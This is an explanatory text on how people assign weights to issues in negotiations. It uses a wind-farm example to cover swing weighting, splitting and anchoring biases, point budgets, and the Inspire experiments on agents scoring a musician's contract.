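Monat tested swing weighting on a harder case, three cars that cost $22,900, $23,000 and $23,100. The middle car had slightly better mileage and styling than the cheapest one and performed equally well. Yet six of the 42 participants gave swing weights that ranked the cheapest car above it. In a similar experiment with televisions, about 23 per cent ranked a set above a slightly better one that cost $9 more. The participants with wrong rankings had usually given price a large weight, apparently because price is important to them in general.

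Monat prefers that people name an excellent and a terrible price from their own experience, score the actual prices between those two, and then state importance weights without considering the range. All 42 participants ranked the three cars as he expected. But on a scale that typically ran from $18,000 to $31,000, a $100 difference barely changes the score, so nearly any weights would have given that ranking. He also chose examples with very close prices, and in a third experiment, with guitars, the two methods did about equally well. Most participants did find importance weights easier to give.

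Swing questions can also describe situations that are hard to imagine. *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs* (2021), a case study of an invasive species, notes that they involve unnatural combinations, with every attribute but one at its worst. The developer would never sign a deal for 9 turbines with a high payment and short hours, so it may have little sense of what improving that deal would be worth. The case study instead starts from a more realistic reference state and changes one attribute at a time. The expert's answers give a range of possible weights rather than a single set.

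Checking answers against each other, as in Torgerson's example of the three tones, can reduce the remaining bias. Suppose the developer says that going from 9 turbines to 12 is worth a third as much as going from 6 to 12, and that the payment swing is worth 25/60 as much as going from 6 to 12. Going from 9 to 12 must then be worth 80 per cent of the payment swing. Baron made 63 people resolve inconsistencies of this kind in their judgments of medical side effects. One ratio that should have been 0.5 averaged 0.526 before the corrections and 0.505 after them. The initial error was small, so this doesn't show that the check would correct a developer's weights if they were badly wrong.

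*Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026), which used swing weighting in interviews with stakeholders, recommends a thorough sensitivity analysis when there is little time for questions. In the wind-farm talks, the analysis should include much lower weights for the turbines.

### Ranges that change during the talks

Negotiators often have to give their weights before they know which options are realistic, whereas someone choosing a flat can usually list the flats before weighting their attributes. The other side may later rule out some options or propose new ones. If the software rescales the scores so that the worst remaining option is always zero, every such change makes the old weights wrong.

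New options cause the opposite error from the one in the grid company example. Suppose the residents open by demanding only 3 turbines, which nobody expects the developer to accept and which would cost it another £3 million compared with 6. The turbine swing grows to £9 million, and the weights should become 69, 19 and 12. If the developer adds the new option but keeps 60, 25 and 15, the same 60 points cover a wider range. The difference between 9 turbines and 12 shrinks from 20 points to about 13, while the difference between a medium and a high payment stays at 15. An agreement for 9 turbines with a medium payment now scores higher than one for 12 with a high payment, although it would leave the developer £500,000 worse off.

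The simplest protection is to keep the original scale when the options change. If 6 turbines is no longer an option, the developer can cross out that row and keep 60 points for 12 turbines and 40 for 9. If the residents propose 3 turbines, the developer can give that option −30. The worst available option then no longer scores zero, but the sheet ranks all the packages correctly and the threshold stays at 55. Monat mentions a similar procedure, which sets 0 at a "neutral" level and 100 at a "good" one and lets options score below 0 or above 100.

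*Prioritising data items for business analytics* (2020) combines such fixed levels with swing weighting by having participants compare swings from neutral to good. According to Morton and Fasolo, some analysts claim that with these levels, swing weights closely match the importance weights people give directly, but the two knew of no direct tests of this. If the claim is true, a negotiator's intuitive sense of importance could be usable, provided the scale runs from neutral to good. The developer would still have to decide what counts as a neutral payment to a village fund, and the residents might choose a very different figure.

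A fixed scale keeps weights right only if they were right to begin with, so the developer should still ask about swings when it first fills in the sheet. It should also give the swings to anyone negotiating on its behalf. An agent who knows only that "turbines matter most" may keep pushing for 12 turbines after 6 is no longer an option, and accept a high payment to the village to get the last three. An agent who knows that those three turbines are worth £2 million, and that the difference between a high and a low payment is worth £2.5 million, can see this is a bad trade.

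## How the list of issues and the size of the budget change the answers

Suppose the wind-farm parties' form splits working hours into two issues, weekday hours and Saturday hours, but keeps all the same options. Nobody's preferences have changed, so the two issues should together get the points that working hours got before, 30 from the residents and 15 from the developer. In experiments, splitting an issue usually raises its total.

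### Splitting one issue into two

People tend to give an objective more weight when it is split into more parts, which decision analysts call *splitting bias*. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight three broad objectives, divided into three to six attributes in total. The objectives divided in more detail got significantly more weight. The effect appeared with several ways of asking, but it was smaller when the researchers calculated the weights from people's judgments of whole alternatives.

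In an experiment reported in Pöyhönen's dissertation, *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (1998), people first weighted two whole objectives, then weighted their parts, two for one objective and four for the other. The average weight of the objective with four parts rose from about half to 64 per cent. If everyone had given all six parts the same weight, it would have been 67 per cent.

But one person in that average gave the objective 77 per cent as a single item and 79 per cent when it was split into four parts, which is hardly a bias. Others gave it less weight when it was split. Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen (2001), in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, report that dividing an attribute can raise or lower its weight and can change how the attributes rank. They think this happens because people's numbers mainly express the ranking of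 the issues, and only partly how much each one matters.

Splitting an issue can lower its total weight under the rank order centroid, the formula that gives three ranked issues weights of 61, 28 and 11. The residents rank the payment first, hours second and turbines third. If the payment is divided into cash for the village fund, worth 26 points to them, and cheaper electricity, worth 24, then hours move into first place with 30. The formula now gives the four issues weights of 52, 27, 15 and 6. The payment's total weight falls from 61 to 42 and the weight of hours rises from 28 to 52, although the residents ranked everything correctly both times. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, warn about this problem with weights based only on ranks.

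It isn't always clear which of the two answers is wrong. Weber and colleagues suggest that spelling out the parts of an objective makes them easier to notice and recall. A resident who reads "Saturday hours" may remember that the village holds its market on Saturdays, in which case the higher weight is probably better. The bias may also come partly from insensitivity to ranges, since half an issue has a smaller swing and people may not cut its points enough.

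### The pull toward equal shares

A simple explanation for the usual increase is that people spread their points evenly. Someone who divides 100 points equally among the issues gives working hours about 33 points when it is one of three issues, and 50 in total when it is split into two, making four issues.

Few people do exactly this, but many may start from there. Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, base a model on the idea that people begin with equal weights and then adjust them toward their real preferences, but not far enough. For a plain list of n issues, a simple way to write this is

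stated weight = (1 − d) × true weight + d × 100 / n

where d is 0 for someone who adjusts fully and 1 for someone who doesn't adjust at all. Suppose d is 0.2 for the residents. They then give working hours 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 33.3, or about 31 points, as a single issue. If the form splits hours into two parts worth 15 each, each part gets 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 25 = 17 points, which makes 34 altogether.

People do something similar when they divide money. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005) found in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation* that the way people grouped options affected how they shared money among beneficiaries, spread pleasant experiences over time and chose from menus. The researchers call this *partition dependence*. People seem to sort options into groups and then spread their choices evenly over the groups, so the headings on a form could affect how they allocate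 points as much as the number of lines under each heading does.

Having a good reason for an allocation doesn't seem to prevent this. Williams (2020) describes research in which people allocated resources according to need, yet the way the experimenters had divided the options still strongly influenced them.

Not every kind of grouping has a clear effect. In three experiments with 300 participants, Zax, Bass and colleagues repeated one of Fox, Ratner and Lieb's set-ups, in which people choose sweets from several bowls. They found no clear evidence that the arrangement of the bowls affected the choices. They don't dispute partition dependence in general, but a negotiator shouldn't assume that every change of layout will shift the points.

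Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2021), in *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making*, tested point allocation itself. They had 146 university students weight the attributes of different kinds of public transport, using five methods. Point allocation was among the three methods with more *equalising bias*, the tendency to give different attributes the same weight. The two methods with less of it rely on comparing attributes in pairs. (This is compatible with the earlier finding that point allocation produces steeper weights than free rating, because free rating wasn't one of the five.)

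Evidence from real decisions seems at first to contradict this. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, collected weights from 61 environmental and energy cases. In many of these cases, the people giving the weights had a stake in the outcome. They checked for equalising bias in 96 sets of weights for the main objectives. On average, the lowest weight in a set was 15 per cent and the highest was 43 per cent, and the two were nearly equal in only about 5 per cent of the sets.

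That rules out the idea that most people split the total equally, but there could still be a weaker pull toward equal shares. With d at 0.2, the residents' weights are 23, 47 and 31, and nobody would suspect from these that the residents had started from equal shares. Marttunen and colleagues also suggest that students in an experiment may have no clear preferences and fall back on equal weights more readily than people with something at stake.

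Averages can be equal even if nobody spreads their points evenly. If three villagers each give 80 points to a different issue and 10 to each of the other two, every issue averages about 33. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen criticise earlier experiments for drawing conclusions about individuals from such averages. The residents' group should look at its members' separate sheets before concluding that the villagers care about every issue equally.

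### Starting numbers

*Anchoring* is the tendency to stay too close to the first number one sees. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people saw a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. Those who had seen 10 guessed 25 per cent on average, and those who had seen 65 guessed 45.

Weighting methods often supply a starting number too, so that people work up from 10 for the least important issue or down from 100 for the most important one. In *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation* (2022), Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan had students in Tehran do both for four attributes of a journey across the city: cost, time, comfort and pollution. These are the average weights for the 108 students who named the same most and least important attributes each time:

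| Attribute | Starting at 10 | Starting at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Most important | 42.0 | 36.2 |
| Second | 30.6 | 28.3 |
| Third | 20.7 | 22.8 |
| Least important | 6.8 | 12.8 |

The top attribute weighed about six times as much as the bottom one when respondents started at 10, but less than three times as much when they started at 100.

Rezaei and colleagues mention one person in an earlier study whose answers show how this can happen. That person scored three attributes 100, 90 and 70 when working down, and 40, 20 and 10 when working up. Rescaled to total 100, the first set gives weights of 38, 35 and 27, and the second gives 57, 29 and 14. People tend to move in steps of about ten. Near 100, such a step barely changes the ratio between two scores, but going from 10 to 20 doubles it.

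One possible remedy is the *best-worst method*, in which people compare every attribute with the most important one and then with the least important one, and a program finds the weights that best fit both sets of answers. Among the same students, this method gave the top attribute an average weight of 55.5 per cent, compared with 42.5 and 36.7 for the other two methods. Rezaei and colleagues conclude that these weights are less biased, because they expect both single starting points to make weights too equal, as Rezaei had found in an earlier experiment with known correct answers. But nobody knows how much the students really cared about comfort or pollution, so the best-worst method could also have made the weights too unequal.

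Point allocation doesn't require a starting number, and the anchoring experiment didn't test this method. But the designer of a form can easily add a starting number by filling in equal shares for the user to change. If the developer started with 33 points beside each issue and moved only halfway to its true weights, it would end up with 47 points for turbines, 29 for the payment and 24 for hours. The turbines would then weigh only 1.6 times as much as the payment, so the developer's sheet would rank the package with the middle option on every issue above the one it really prefers, which has 12 turbines, a high payment and medium hours. A blank form with a running count of the points left would avoid suggesting an answer.

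### Ten, a hundred or a thousand points

In theory the total makes no difference, because 6, 2.5 and 1.5 points out of 10 give the same weights as 60, 25 and 15 out of 100. But people normally use whole numbers, so a larger total gives them more possible answers. There are 66 ways to divide 10 whole points among three issues, 5,151 to divide 100, and 501,501 to divide 1,000.

With ten points, the developer can't give its true weights. It has to choose something like 6, 3 and 1 or 6, 2 and 2, and the choice matters:

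| Developer's weights | 12 turbines, medium payment, short hours | 12 turbines, high payment, medium hours |
|---|---|---|
| True weights: 60, 25, 15 | 75 | 70 |
| 6, 3 and 1 out of 10 | 78 | 67 |
| 6, 2 and 2 out of 10 | 72 | 73 |

A total of 100 solves this problem only if people use the extra precision. Pöyhönen found that people who started from 10 tended to give multiples of ten. A developer that does the same with 100 points has the same options it had with ten, and so does one that divides 1,000 points in hundreds. The size of the steps therefore matters more than the total. If the developer rounds the payment from 25 points to 20, it understates the payment's value by £500,000.

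Users of Inspire also like round numbers. In *Representative Decision-Making and the Propensity to Use Round and Sharp Numbers* (2018), Kersten, Roszkowska and Wachowicz studied agents who had to turn bar graphs and a written description of their principals' preferences into points. The agents used round numbers more often than "sharp" ones, although most used a mixture. Those who relied more on round numbers were less accurate, but agents who mixed the two kinds were the most accurate.

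Banning round numbers would therefore be a mistake. Sometimes the right answer is 60, and an agent who writes 61.5 to look careful makes the sheet less accurate. Careless agents may also round more and make more mistakes of other kinds, in which case forcing them to write 23 or 37 wouldn't help much.

Neither the Inspire study nor the anchoring experiment compared budgets of different sizes, so they don't show whether a larger budget makes people more precise or whether people just scale up the same allocation. An experiment could test this by having similar people divide 10, 100 or 1,000 points among the same issues.

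A larger total is useful for a long list. In Marttunen and colleagues' cases with more than 15 detailed objectives, 41 per cent of the weights were 2 per cent or less. With a budget of ten whole points, all of those weights would have had to be recorded as zero. Even with 100 points, someone who allocates them in multiples of five across 20 issues has an average of one five-point step per issue.

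Long lists can also give minor issues too much combined weight, and extra points can't fix this. The highest weight averaged 40 per cent in the cases with up to five detailed objectives and only 18 per cent in those with more than 15. Much of that difference is arithmetic, since more issues have to share the same total. But in three cases with between 17 and 27 objectives, the five to eight least important ones together weighed as much as the most important one. If people give minor issues a few points each out of politeness, a mediator could trade away what a party cares about most for several things it hardly cares about.

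### Points, money and votes

A form could ask the residents to divide £100,000 instead of 100 points. The weights would probably fall about as steeply as they do with points, but a resident might put down what each item costs rather than how much it matters. They might then give nothing to shorter working hours because the village doesn't pay for them.

The same problem can arise in participatory budgeting, where residents help decide how a town spends its money. A resident who has allocated enough to build a playground has no reason to allocate more, however much they want the playground. If they allocate a larger sum to repairing a road, that may only be because road repairs cost more.

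A survey that asks for votes instead of points may also use different arithmetic. In a *quadratic survey*, people have a fixed budget of credits to spend on votes, and v votes on one issue cost v² credits. Each further vote on an issue costs more than the last, so it makes sense to stop when the next one is no longer worth its price. If every vote has the same influence, people should buy votes in proportion to how much each issue matters to them.

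With 100 credits, the developer would ideally buy 9 votes on turbines, 3.75 on the payment and 2.25 on hours, which are in the right proportions of 60 to 25 to 15. Those votes use about 81, 14 and 5 credits, so anyone who read the credits as issue weights would think that turbines mattered nearly six times as much as the payment, instead of 2.4 times. The size of the budget also matters more here than with ordinary points, because 100 times as many credits buy only ten times as many votes. With 10 credits and whole votes, the developer could buy 3 votes on turbines and 1 on the payment, leaving no credits for hours.

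### Who writes the list

If the form affects the weights, the party that drafts it can influence the other side's sheet. Suppose the developer writes the list and reports its own weights accurately, but the list pulls the residents' weights a fifth of the way toward equal shares. Both sides send their sheets to a mediator who uses the Nash rule, and she recalculates the residents' threshold from the weights they report.

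With hours as a single issue, the pull doesn't change the mediator's choice of 12 turbines, a high payment and medium hours, which is worth 70 points to the developer and 65 to the residents. If the developer lists weekday and Saturday hours separately, the residents' weight for hours rises from 31 to 34. Assuming the parties keep both kinds of hours at the same level, the mediator now picks 12 turbines, a medium payment and short hours. The developer gets 75 points and the residents, by their true weights, get 60. The weight of 34 overstates how much the residents care about hours, so the mediator gives them shorter hours, which lowers the developer's score by 10 points, and reduces the payment, which raises it by 15.

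In this case, the drafter gains by splitting an issue on which it can give way with little loss, but splitting the issue it cares about most can leave it worse off. Suppose the residents write the list, divide the payment into two issues, and get their own weights right, while the developer's weights are pulled a fifth of the way toward equal shares. The developer then appears to care more about the payment. The rule again selects the medium payment, and the residents lose 5 points by splitting the issue.

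These are calculations, not experimental results. A real drafter who splits an issue would be taking a risk, because some people respond to a split by lowering the weight, and the drafter may not know who will. Leaving an issue out is more reliable. If the developer's list has no deposit to pay for removing the turbines, the residents can't give it any points, and a program that searches for good packages will never suggest one.

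The wording of the issues may also affect how people divide their points. Marttunen and colleagues cite an experiment on pollution control in which people gave too much weight to emissions compared with the illness they caused. In their own collection of cases, environmental objectives had an average weight of 38 per cent and economic ones 22 per cent. One explanation they consider is that people feel they ought to put the environment first, especially when nobody has spelled out the consequences. Another is that few of the people giving the weights would have had to pay. If the first explanation is right, residents might give more points to "protecting the countryside" than to "number of turbines", even though both headings cover the same options.

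### Agreed lists and grouped issues

Agreeing on the list before anyone allocates points protects both parties against omissions and loaded names, provided each side reads the draft carefully. They can also look for duplicates by asking, for any two items, whether a deal could be good on one and bad on the other. If it couldn't, they should combine the items. But agreement doesn't remove the tendency toward equal shares, and two parties anxious to leave nothing out may agree on a list that is far too long. Marttunen and colleagues suggest looking for ways to simplify any list with more than 15 items.

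Another reply is *hierarchical weighting*. The residents first divide 100 points among broad headings and then divide each heading's points among the issues under it:

issue weight = heading's weight × issue's share of that heading

If residents first allocate points to working hours as a whole, later splitting them into weekday and Saturday hours can't raise their total. In Rezaei and colleagues' experiment on equalising bias, weighting in stages reduced the bias with all five methods, including point allocation.

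But people can also spread points too evenly over the headings. Suppose the developer proposes putting only working hours under "construction", and turbines and the payment under "the finished wind farm". Someone who divides everything equally now gives hours 50 points. The residents, with their weaker pull toward an equal split, give hours 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 50 = 34. This is the same as when the developer listed hours twice, and the mediator picks the same package.

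Marttunen and colleagues found signs of this in practice and call it *asymmetry bias*. They compared the largest and smallest branches in 23 cases where the branches contained different numbers of objectives. In 71 per cent of the 103 sets of weights, objectives in the smallest branch weighed more on average than those in the largest. In about a third of the sets, the branches had roughly equal total weights despite their different sizes. They also looked at 20 sets in which the most important objective wasn't in the most important branch, and in 17 of these it was in the smallest branch.

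Some of this could reflect real priorities. Analysts may give an objective its own heading because everyone knows it matters a lot, and the researchers had no true weights to compare the answers with. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if people divided points fairly evenly among headings without counting the issues under each. If one heading has two issues and another has five, giving each issue the same weight requires giving the second heading 2.5 times as many points, which isn't obvious.

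Some analysts hide the detailed issues until people have weighted the headings. This stops people from favouring a heading because it has a long list under it, but they then weight a heading such as "construction" without knowing exactly what it covers. Marttunen and colleagues prefer to start with the detailed issues and work up, because people then understand better what is at stake. They also recommend giving headings similar numbers of issues and doing a final check that compares the highest and lowest weights across all headings.

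### Warnings and second answers

Telling people about the bias seems to help less than hoped. *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis* (Hämäläinen and Alaja, 2008) tested instruction and training with local residents and students in a real case about regulating a lake and river system. According to Marttunen and colleagues, splitting bias appeared even when people were instructed to avoid it, and some students treated the task as a calculation exercise aimed at making the bias disappear. Students who do this may give consistent numbers without thinking more carefully about the lake.

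Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (2000), in *There is hope in attribute weighting*, observe that reports on real decisions don't discuss these biases. Pöyhönen says in her dissertation that this is because nobody checks for them in practice. She also describes experiments in which people who knew more about the method showed less bias, but the groups were small and she calls the results very preliminary.

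A mediator could check whether the list of issues affects the weights by asking for them twice, with hours as one issue and then as two. She needs a separate answer for each version and has to address any difference between them. Just showing people both versions isn't enough. Williams mentions a study in which strong partition effects persisted even though participants had seen both ways of dividing the options.

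Averaging the two answers wouldn't remove the bias, since both are pulled toward equal shares. The average of the residents' weights for hours, 30.7 and 34, is about 32, which is still too high. The formula based on Jacobi and Hobbs's idea can do better. An equal share rises from 33.3 points for one issue among three to 50 for two among four, so a difference of 3.3 points between the answers means that d is 3.3 / 16.7, or 0.2. The true weight is then (34 − 0.2 × 50) / 0.8 = 30.

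People's answers also vary randomly, as Bottomley and colleagues found when they had people allocate points twice. If chance can move the difference by 3 points either way, the mediator's estimate of d could be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.38. The correction is more useful for a large group, whose random errors partly cancel out, than for a single spokesman.

For a single party, it is probably better to treat a large difference as a reason to ask another question. Weber and colleagues found that weights based on judgments of whole alternatives suffered somewhat less from splitting, so the mediator can ask the residents to compare two complete packages. Both have 12 turbines, but one has a high payment and medium hours, and the other has a medium payment and short hours. After the developer has listed hours twice, these packages score almost the same on the residents' sheet, at 62 and 61.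 If the residents immediately say they prefer the higher payment, the mediator should reduce their weight for hours before recommending anything.

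## Errors in turning known priorities into points

Researchers can't check the residents' points against a known right answer, but they can ask people to score somebody else's priorities. In the Inspire exercise about a musician's contract, students negotiate as agents for principals whose priorities appear in the case materials. Researchers can then measure the errors by comparing each agent's score sheet with the materials.

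### The musician's contract

In this exercise, Mosico-Fado, the Fado agent represents a singer, Ms. Sonata, and the Mosico agent represents an entertainment company. They have to agree on the number of promotional concerts (5 to 8), the number of new songs (11 to 15), the royalty rate (1.5, 2, 2.5 or 3 per cent) and the signing bonus ($125,000, $150,000 or $200,000), which gives the 240 possible packages.

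The materials describe each principal's priorities in words and pictures but don't give points. Ms. Sonata cares equally about the concerts and the songs, less about the bonus, and least about the royalties. She wants as few concerts as possible, and she minds the eighth much more than the sixth or seventh. She ideally wants 14 songs. She thinks 15 is slightly too many but prefers it to 13.

Researchers measured the pictures to produce a reference sheet. The scores that Wachowicz and Roszkowska published for complete contracts imply a weight of 32 for the concerts, so the songs must also have 32, which leaves 36 points for the other two issues. If the bonus gets 20 of these and the royalties get 16, Ms. Sonata's sheet looks like this:

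| Issue | Weight | Option scores |
|---|---|---|
| Concerts | 32 | 5 concerts: 32; 6: 25; 7: 18; 8: 0 |
| Songs | 32 | 14 songs: 32; then 15, 13 and 12 in that order; 11: 0 |
| Signing bonus | 20 | $200,000: 20; $150,000: 13; $125,000: 0 |
| Royalties | 16 | 3%: 16; 2.5%: 14; 2%: 5; 1.5%: 0 |

Students from eight countries took part in two experiments in 2015 and 2016. The first showed the priorities as circles of different sizes, and the second showed them as bars of different heights. Only the Fado agents had the same written description both times, so the researchers concentrated on them and analysed 174 Fado score sheets from the circle experiment and 161 from the bar experiment.

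### Two measures of accuracy

The *ordinal accuracy index* measures whether agents put things in the right order. An agent has to rank the issues correctly, and also the options within each issue. With n issues, the index is

ordinal accuracy = number of correct rankings / (n + 1)

A Fado agent who gets four of the five rankings right therefore has an index of 0.8, whether the mistake in the fifth is large or small.

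The *cardinal inaccuracy index* measures how far the agent's numbers are from the principal's. Let wₖ be the principal's weight for issue k and aₖ the agent's. Let pₖ(x) and qₖ(x) be the principal's and the agent's scores for option x, each divided by that person's own weight for the issue. Then

cardinal inaccuracy = Σₖ |wₖ − aₖ| + Σₖ wₖ × Σₓ |pₖ(x) − qₖ(x)|

The first part of the index measures errors in the issue weights, and the second measures errors in the spacing of the options. Dividing by the weights avoids counting the same error twice. If an agent gives the concerts too many points but spaces the options correctly, only the first part goes up.

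Suppose an agent gives the concerts the correct 32 points but spaces the four options evenly, at 32, 21.3, 10.7 and 0. The ranking is correct, so ordinal accuracy isn't affected. But the 6-concert option gets 3.7 points too few and the 7-concert option gets 7.3 too few, which adds 11 to the cardinal index.

The two indexes can disagree about which agent did better. Here are three possible sets of issue weights:

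| Concerts, songs, bonus, royalties | Issue ranking | Sum of errors in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 33, 31, 20, 16 | Wrong | 2 |
| 32, 32, 16, 20 | Wrong | 8 |
| 45, 45, 6, 4 | Correct | 52 |

Ms. Sonata would be much better off with the agent who wrote 33 and 31 than with the one who wrote 45 and 45, even though only the second agent ranked the issues correctly. In the experiments, though, agents with more correct rankings also tended to have more accurate numbers.

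The cardinal index calls for some caution. The researchers measured the pictures to get exact scores, but the instructions for the bar version told agents that the bars were only indicative and hadn't been measured precisely. An agent who gave the concerts 35 points instead of 32 hadn't necessarily misunderstood anything. Agents had less excuse for getting the order of the priorities wrong, since the text stated most of it outright.

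### What the agents got wrong

Only 21.8 per cent of the Fado agents in the circle experiment and 22.4 per cent in the bar experiment got all five rankings right. The average index was 0.64 with circles and 0.65 with bars, or a little over three correct rankings out of five. About 7 per cent of agents didn't get a single ranking right.

The agents had the most trouble with the issue weights, which only 34.5 per cent ranked correctly in the circle experiment and 28 per cent in the bar experiment. One reason is that Ms. Sonata considers the concerts and the songs equally important, so an agent who gave them 33 and 31 points ranked them incorrectly, even though the difference would hardly ever affect a decision.

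Some errors may also have come from the order of the issues on the form. The description listed them from most to least important, with the bonus before the royalties, but the scoring screen reversed these two. An agent who worked out 32, 32, 20 and 16 from the description and typed the numbers in that order would have given the royalties 20 and the bonus 16. The researchers think many agents didn't notice the change. Nobody ran the exercise with the lists in matching order, so it isn't clear how many of the errors came from the reversed order and how many from the tie.

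For the concerts, the royalties and the bonus, 70 to 80 per cent of agents ranked the options correctly. Ms. Sonata's preferences on each of these issues run steadily in one direction. Fewer agents ranked the song options correctly, because her preferences there are *non-monotonic*, rising up to 14 songs and then falling. The text may have made this harder, because agents first read that she must write as many new songs as she can and only later that 15 is too many. An agent who remembered only the first statement would have given 15 songs the top score.

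The choice of picture had little effect on the rankings, but circles caused a problem with the numbers. A circle twice as wide as another has four times the area, so it could mean that an issue is twice or four times as important. People also tend to underestimate the area of large circles. In older experiments, the perceived area was roughly the true area raised to a power between 0.8 and 0.91, so a circle with four times the area looks only 3.0 to 3.5 times as big.

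Agents who saw circles were about as accurate on average as those who saw bars if the researchers assumed that a circle's width represented the points, but significantly less accurate if the researchers assumed that its area did. The choice of assumption changed the measured inaccuracy by about 10 points on average. Among agents who got every ranking right, those who saw bars had significantly more accurate numbers under either assumption. A principal who wants to draw her priorities should therefore use bars, or at least explain how to read the circles.

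### Misread offers and final agreements

An agent with an inaccurate sheet can mistake a loss for a gain. Suppose the draft contract has 7 concerts, 14 songs, 2 per cent royalties and a $150,000 bonus. The company offers 2.5 per cent and $200,000 in return for an eighth concert. The agent who spaced the concert scores evenly thinks Ms. Sonata would lose 10.7 points on the extra concert and gain 16 on the better terms, for a net gain of about 5. But she would actually lose 18 points on the concert, for a net loss of 2. The company would also lose 2 points by its reference scores, because the extra concert is worth less to it than what it would pay.

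To measure how often agents misread moves, the researchers scored every offer on both the agent's sheet and the principal's. They counted a move as correctly read if both sheets showed a concession, both showed the reverse, or both showed no change. In the circle experiment, with areas as the reference, agents with at most one wrong ranking read 93 per cent of moves correctly, compared with 83 per cent for those with two or three wrong. In the bar experiment the figures were 86 and 82 per cent, a difference that could have been due to chance.

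Agents can also recognise a concession but misjudge its size. In the bar experiment, agents with two or three wrong rankings typically misjudged an offer's value by about 9 points, and the average offer they saw was worth about 68. More accurate agents made errors about half as large. An error of 9 points could easily lead an agent to accept a package below the principal's threshold or reject one above it.

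These errors had surprisingly little effect on the final agreements. 143 Fado agents reached an agreement in the circle experiment and 126 did in the bar experiment. The more accurate agents tended to get more for Ms. Sonata, but most differences weren't statistically significant. They also reached efficient agreements more often in most comparisons, but those differences weren't significant. Even in the most successful group, only about two-thirds of the agreements were efficient.

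One reason may be that most pairs agreed on similar packages. Five of the 240 packages accounted for half the agreements in the circle experiment and 60 per cent in the bar experiment. If an obvious compromise attracts almost everyone, a faulty sheet is less likely to do harm. The final package also depends on the other side, and a careful agent can still lose to a tough opponent. The researchers suggest that agents may have scored the realistic options more carefully than the ones they never expected to accept. Some groups were also small, so the experiments could have missed a moderate effect.

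Even when the agreement is good, it matters whether the agent knows what it is worth. In the circle experiment, agents generally overestimated how well they had done for Ms. Sonata. In the bar experiment, they had no significant tendency to overestimate or underestimate. In an earlier Inspire experiment, which also used words and pictures, agents valued their agreements correctly on average, but a principal with only one agent can't rely on errors averaging out. Their errors had a standard deviation of about 15 points. If the errors were normally distributed, as the researchers reported, about a third of the agents were wrong by more than 15 points.

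### Ranking whole packages

Because so many agents have trouble with points, some researchers want to spare them the numbers. In *holistic* methods, the negotiator ranks several complete packages, and a program works out option scores that fit the ranking. One such method, UTASTAR, uses linear programming. For each package A that the negotiator ranks above the next package B, the program tries to satisfy

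V(A) − V(B) ≥ d

where V is the sum of a package's option scores and d is a small positive number. If no set of scores satisfies all these conditions, the program allows for errors in the packages' scores and makes the total error as small as possible.

The negotiator needs a manageable set of packages to rank. A method called MARS starts with the negotiator's ideal package and changes one issue at a time. In the musician's exercise, this gives 13 packages, including the ideal one. Any two differ on at most two issues, so they are fairly easy to compare.

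The wind-farm developer would have seven packages to rank. Its ideal has 12 turbines, a low payment and long hours. From its original sheet, the ranking would be:

| Package | Original weights: 60, 25, 15 | Other possible weights: 55, 35, 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 100 | 100 |
| Ideal, but medium hours | 95 | 98 |
| Ideal, but medium payment | 90 | 96 |
| Ideal, but short hours | 85 | 90 |
| Ideal, but 9 turbines | 80 | 80 |
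| Ideal, but high payment | 75 | 65 |
| Ideal, but 6 turbines | 40 | 45 |

Both sets of scores produce the same ranking, so a program given only the ranking can't determine which is right. But they score packages further from the ideal differently. The original sheet gives 70 points to 12 turbines with a high payment and medium hours, and 65 to the middle option on every issue. The other sheet gives them 63 and 74. The developer could show which sheet is right by comparing those two packages directly, but somebody has to think to ask for that comparison.

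### Did ranking work better?

In their 2018 comparison, Wachowicz and Roszkowska used records from 353 pairs who had reached agreements in the musician's exercise. The students had assigned points in the usual way but were not asked to rank packages. Wachowicz and Roszkowska used each student's points to work out how that student would have ranked the MARS packages, then entered the ranking into a version of UTASTAR.

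Across all agents, the inferred sheets had fewer mistakes in the order of the issues and options, but their numbers were further from the principal's. The better order isn't strong evidence for the method, because the researchers had built the correct order of the options into the program. The program could have automatically corrected an agent who mistakenly thought that 15 songs were best. In a real negotiation, nobody would know the correct order in advance.

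The researchers then looked only at pairs in which both agents had ranked everything correctly. There were just 32. They used each pair's sheets to find the Nash bargaining solution, with both thresholds at zero, and compared it with the true solution from the principals' sheets:

| | Agents' own points | Simulated package ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Found the true Nash package | 9 of 32 (28%) | 5 of 32 (16%) |
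| Average product of the principals' scores | 6,101 | 6,077 |
| Highest possible product | 6,384 | 6,384 |

The average products were almost identical, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The points identified the best package more often, but a gap of four pairs out of 32 could easily be luck. Both methods usually failed to identify the best package, but recommended one with a product about 95 per cent of the maximum.

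A contract with a high product can still be worse for both sides than another contract. Wachowicz and Roszkowska count six inefficient recommendations from the points and four from the rankings, but by their own scores there seem to have been more. Each method recommended a contract with 6 concerts, 14 songs, 2 per cent royalties and a $150,000 bonus to three pairs. This contract gives the company 78 points and Ms. Sonata 75. With 7 concerts and 2.5 per cent royalties instead, they would get 81 and 77. If we count only the recommendations that another contract beats for both principals, the points produced eight inefficient ones and the rankings six. The agents in these pairs had made no ranking mistakes, so getting the order right isn't enough for a mediator who needs to find the best trade.

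Later experiments had people rank packages themselves. In *Can holistic declaration of preferences improve a negotiation offer scoring system?*, Wachowicz and Roszkowska (2022) used simulations to confirm that the method could produce accurate sheets. But when negotiators tried it, it did worse than the 100-point procedure unless the researchers supplied the packages to rank. People who choose their own packages may leave out the comparisons that the program needs most.

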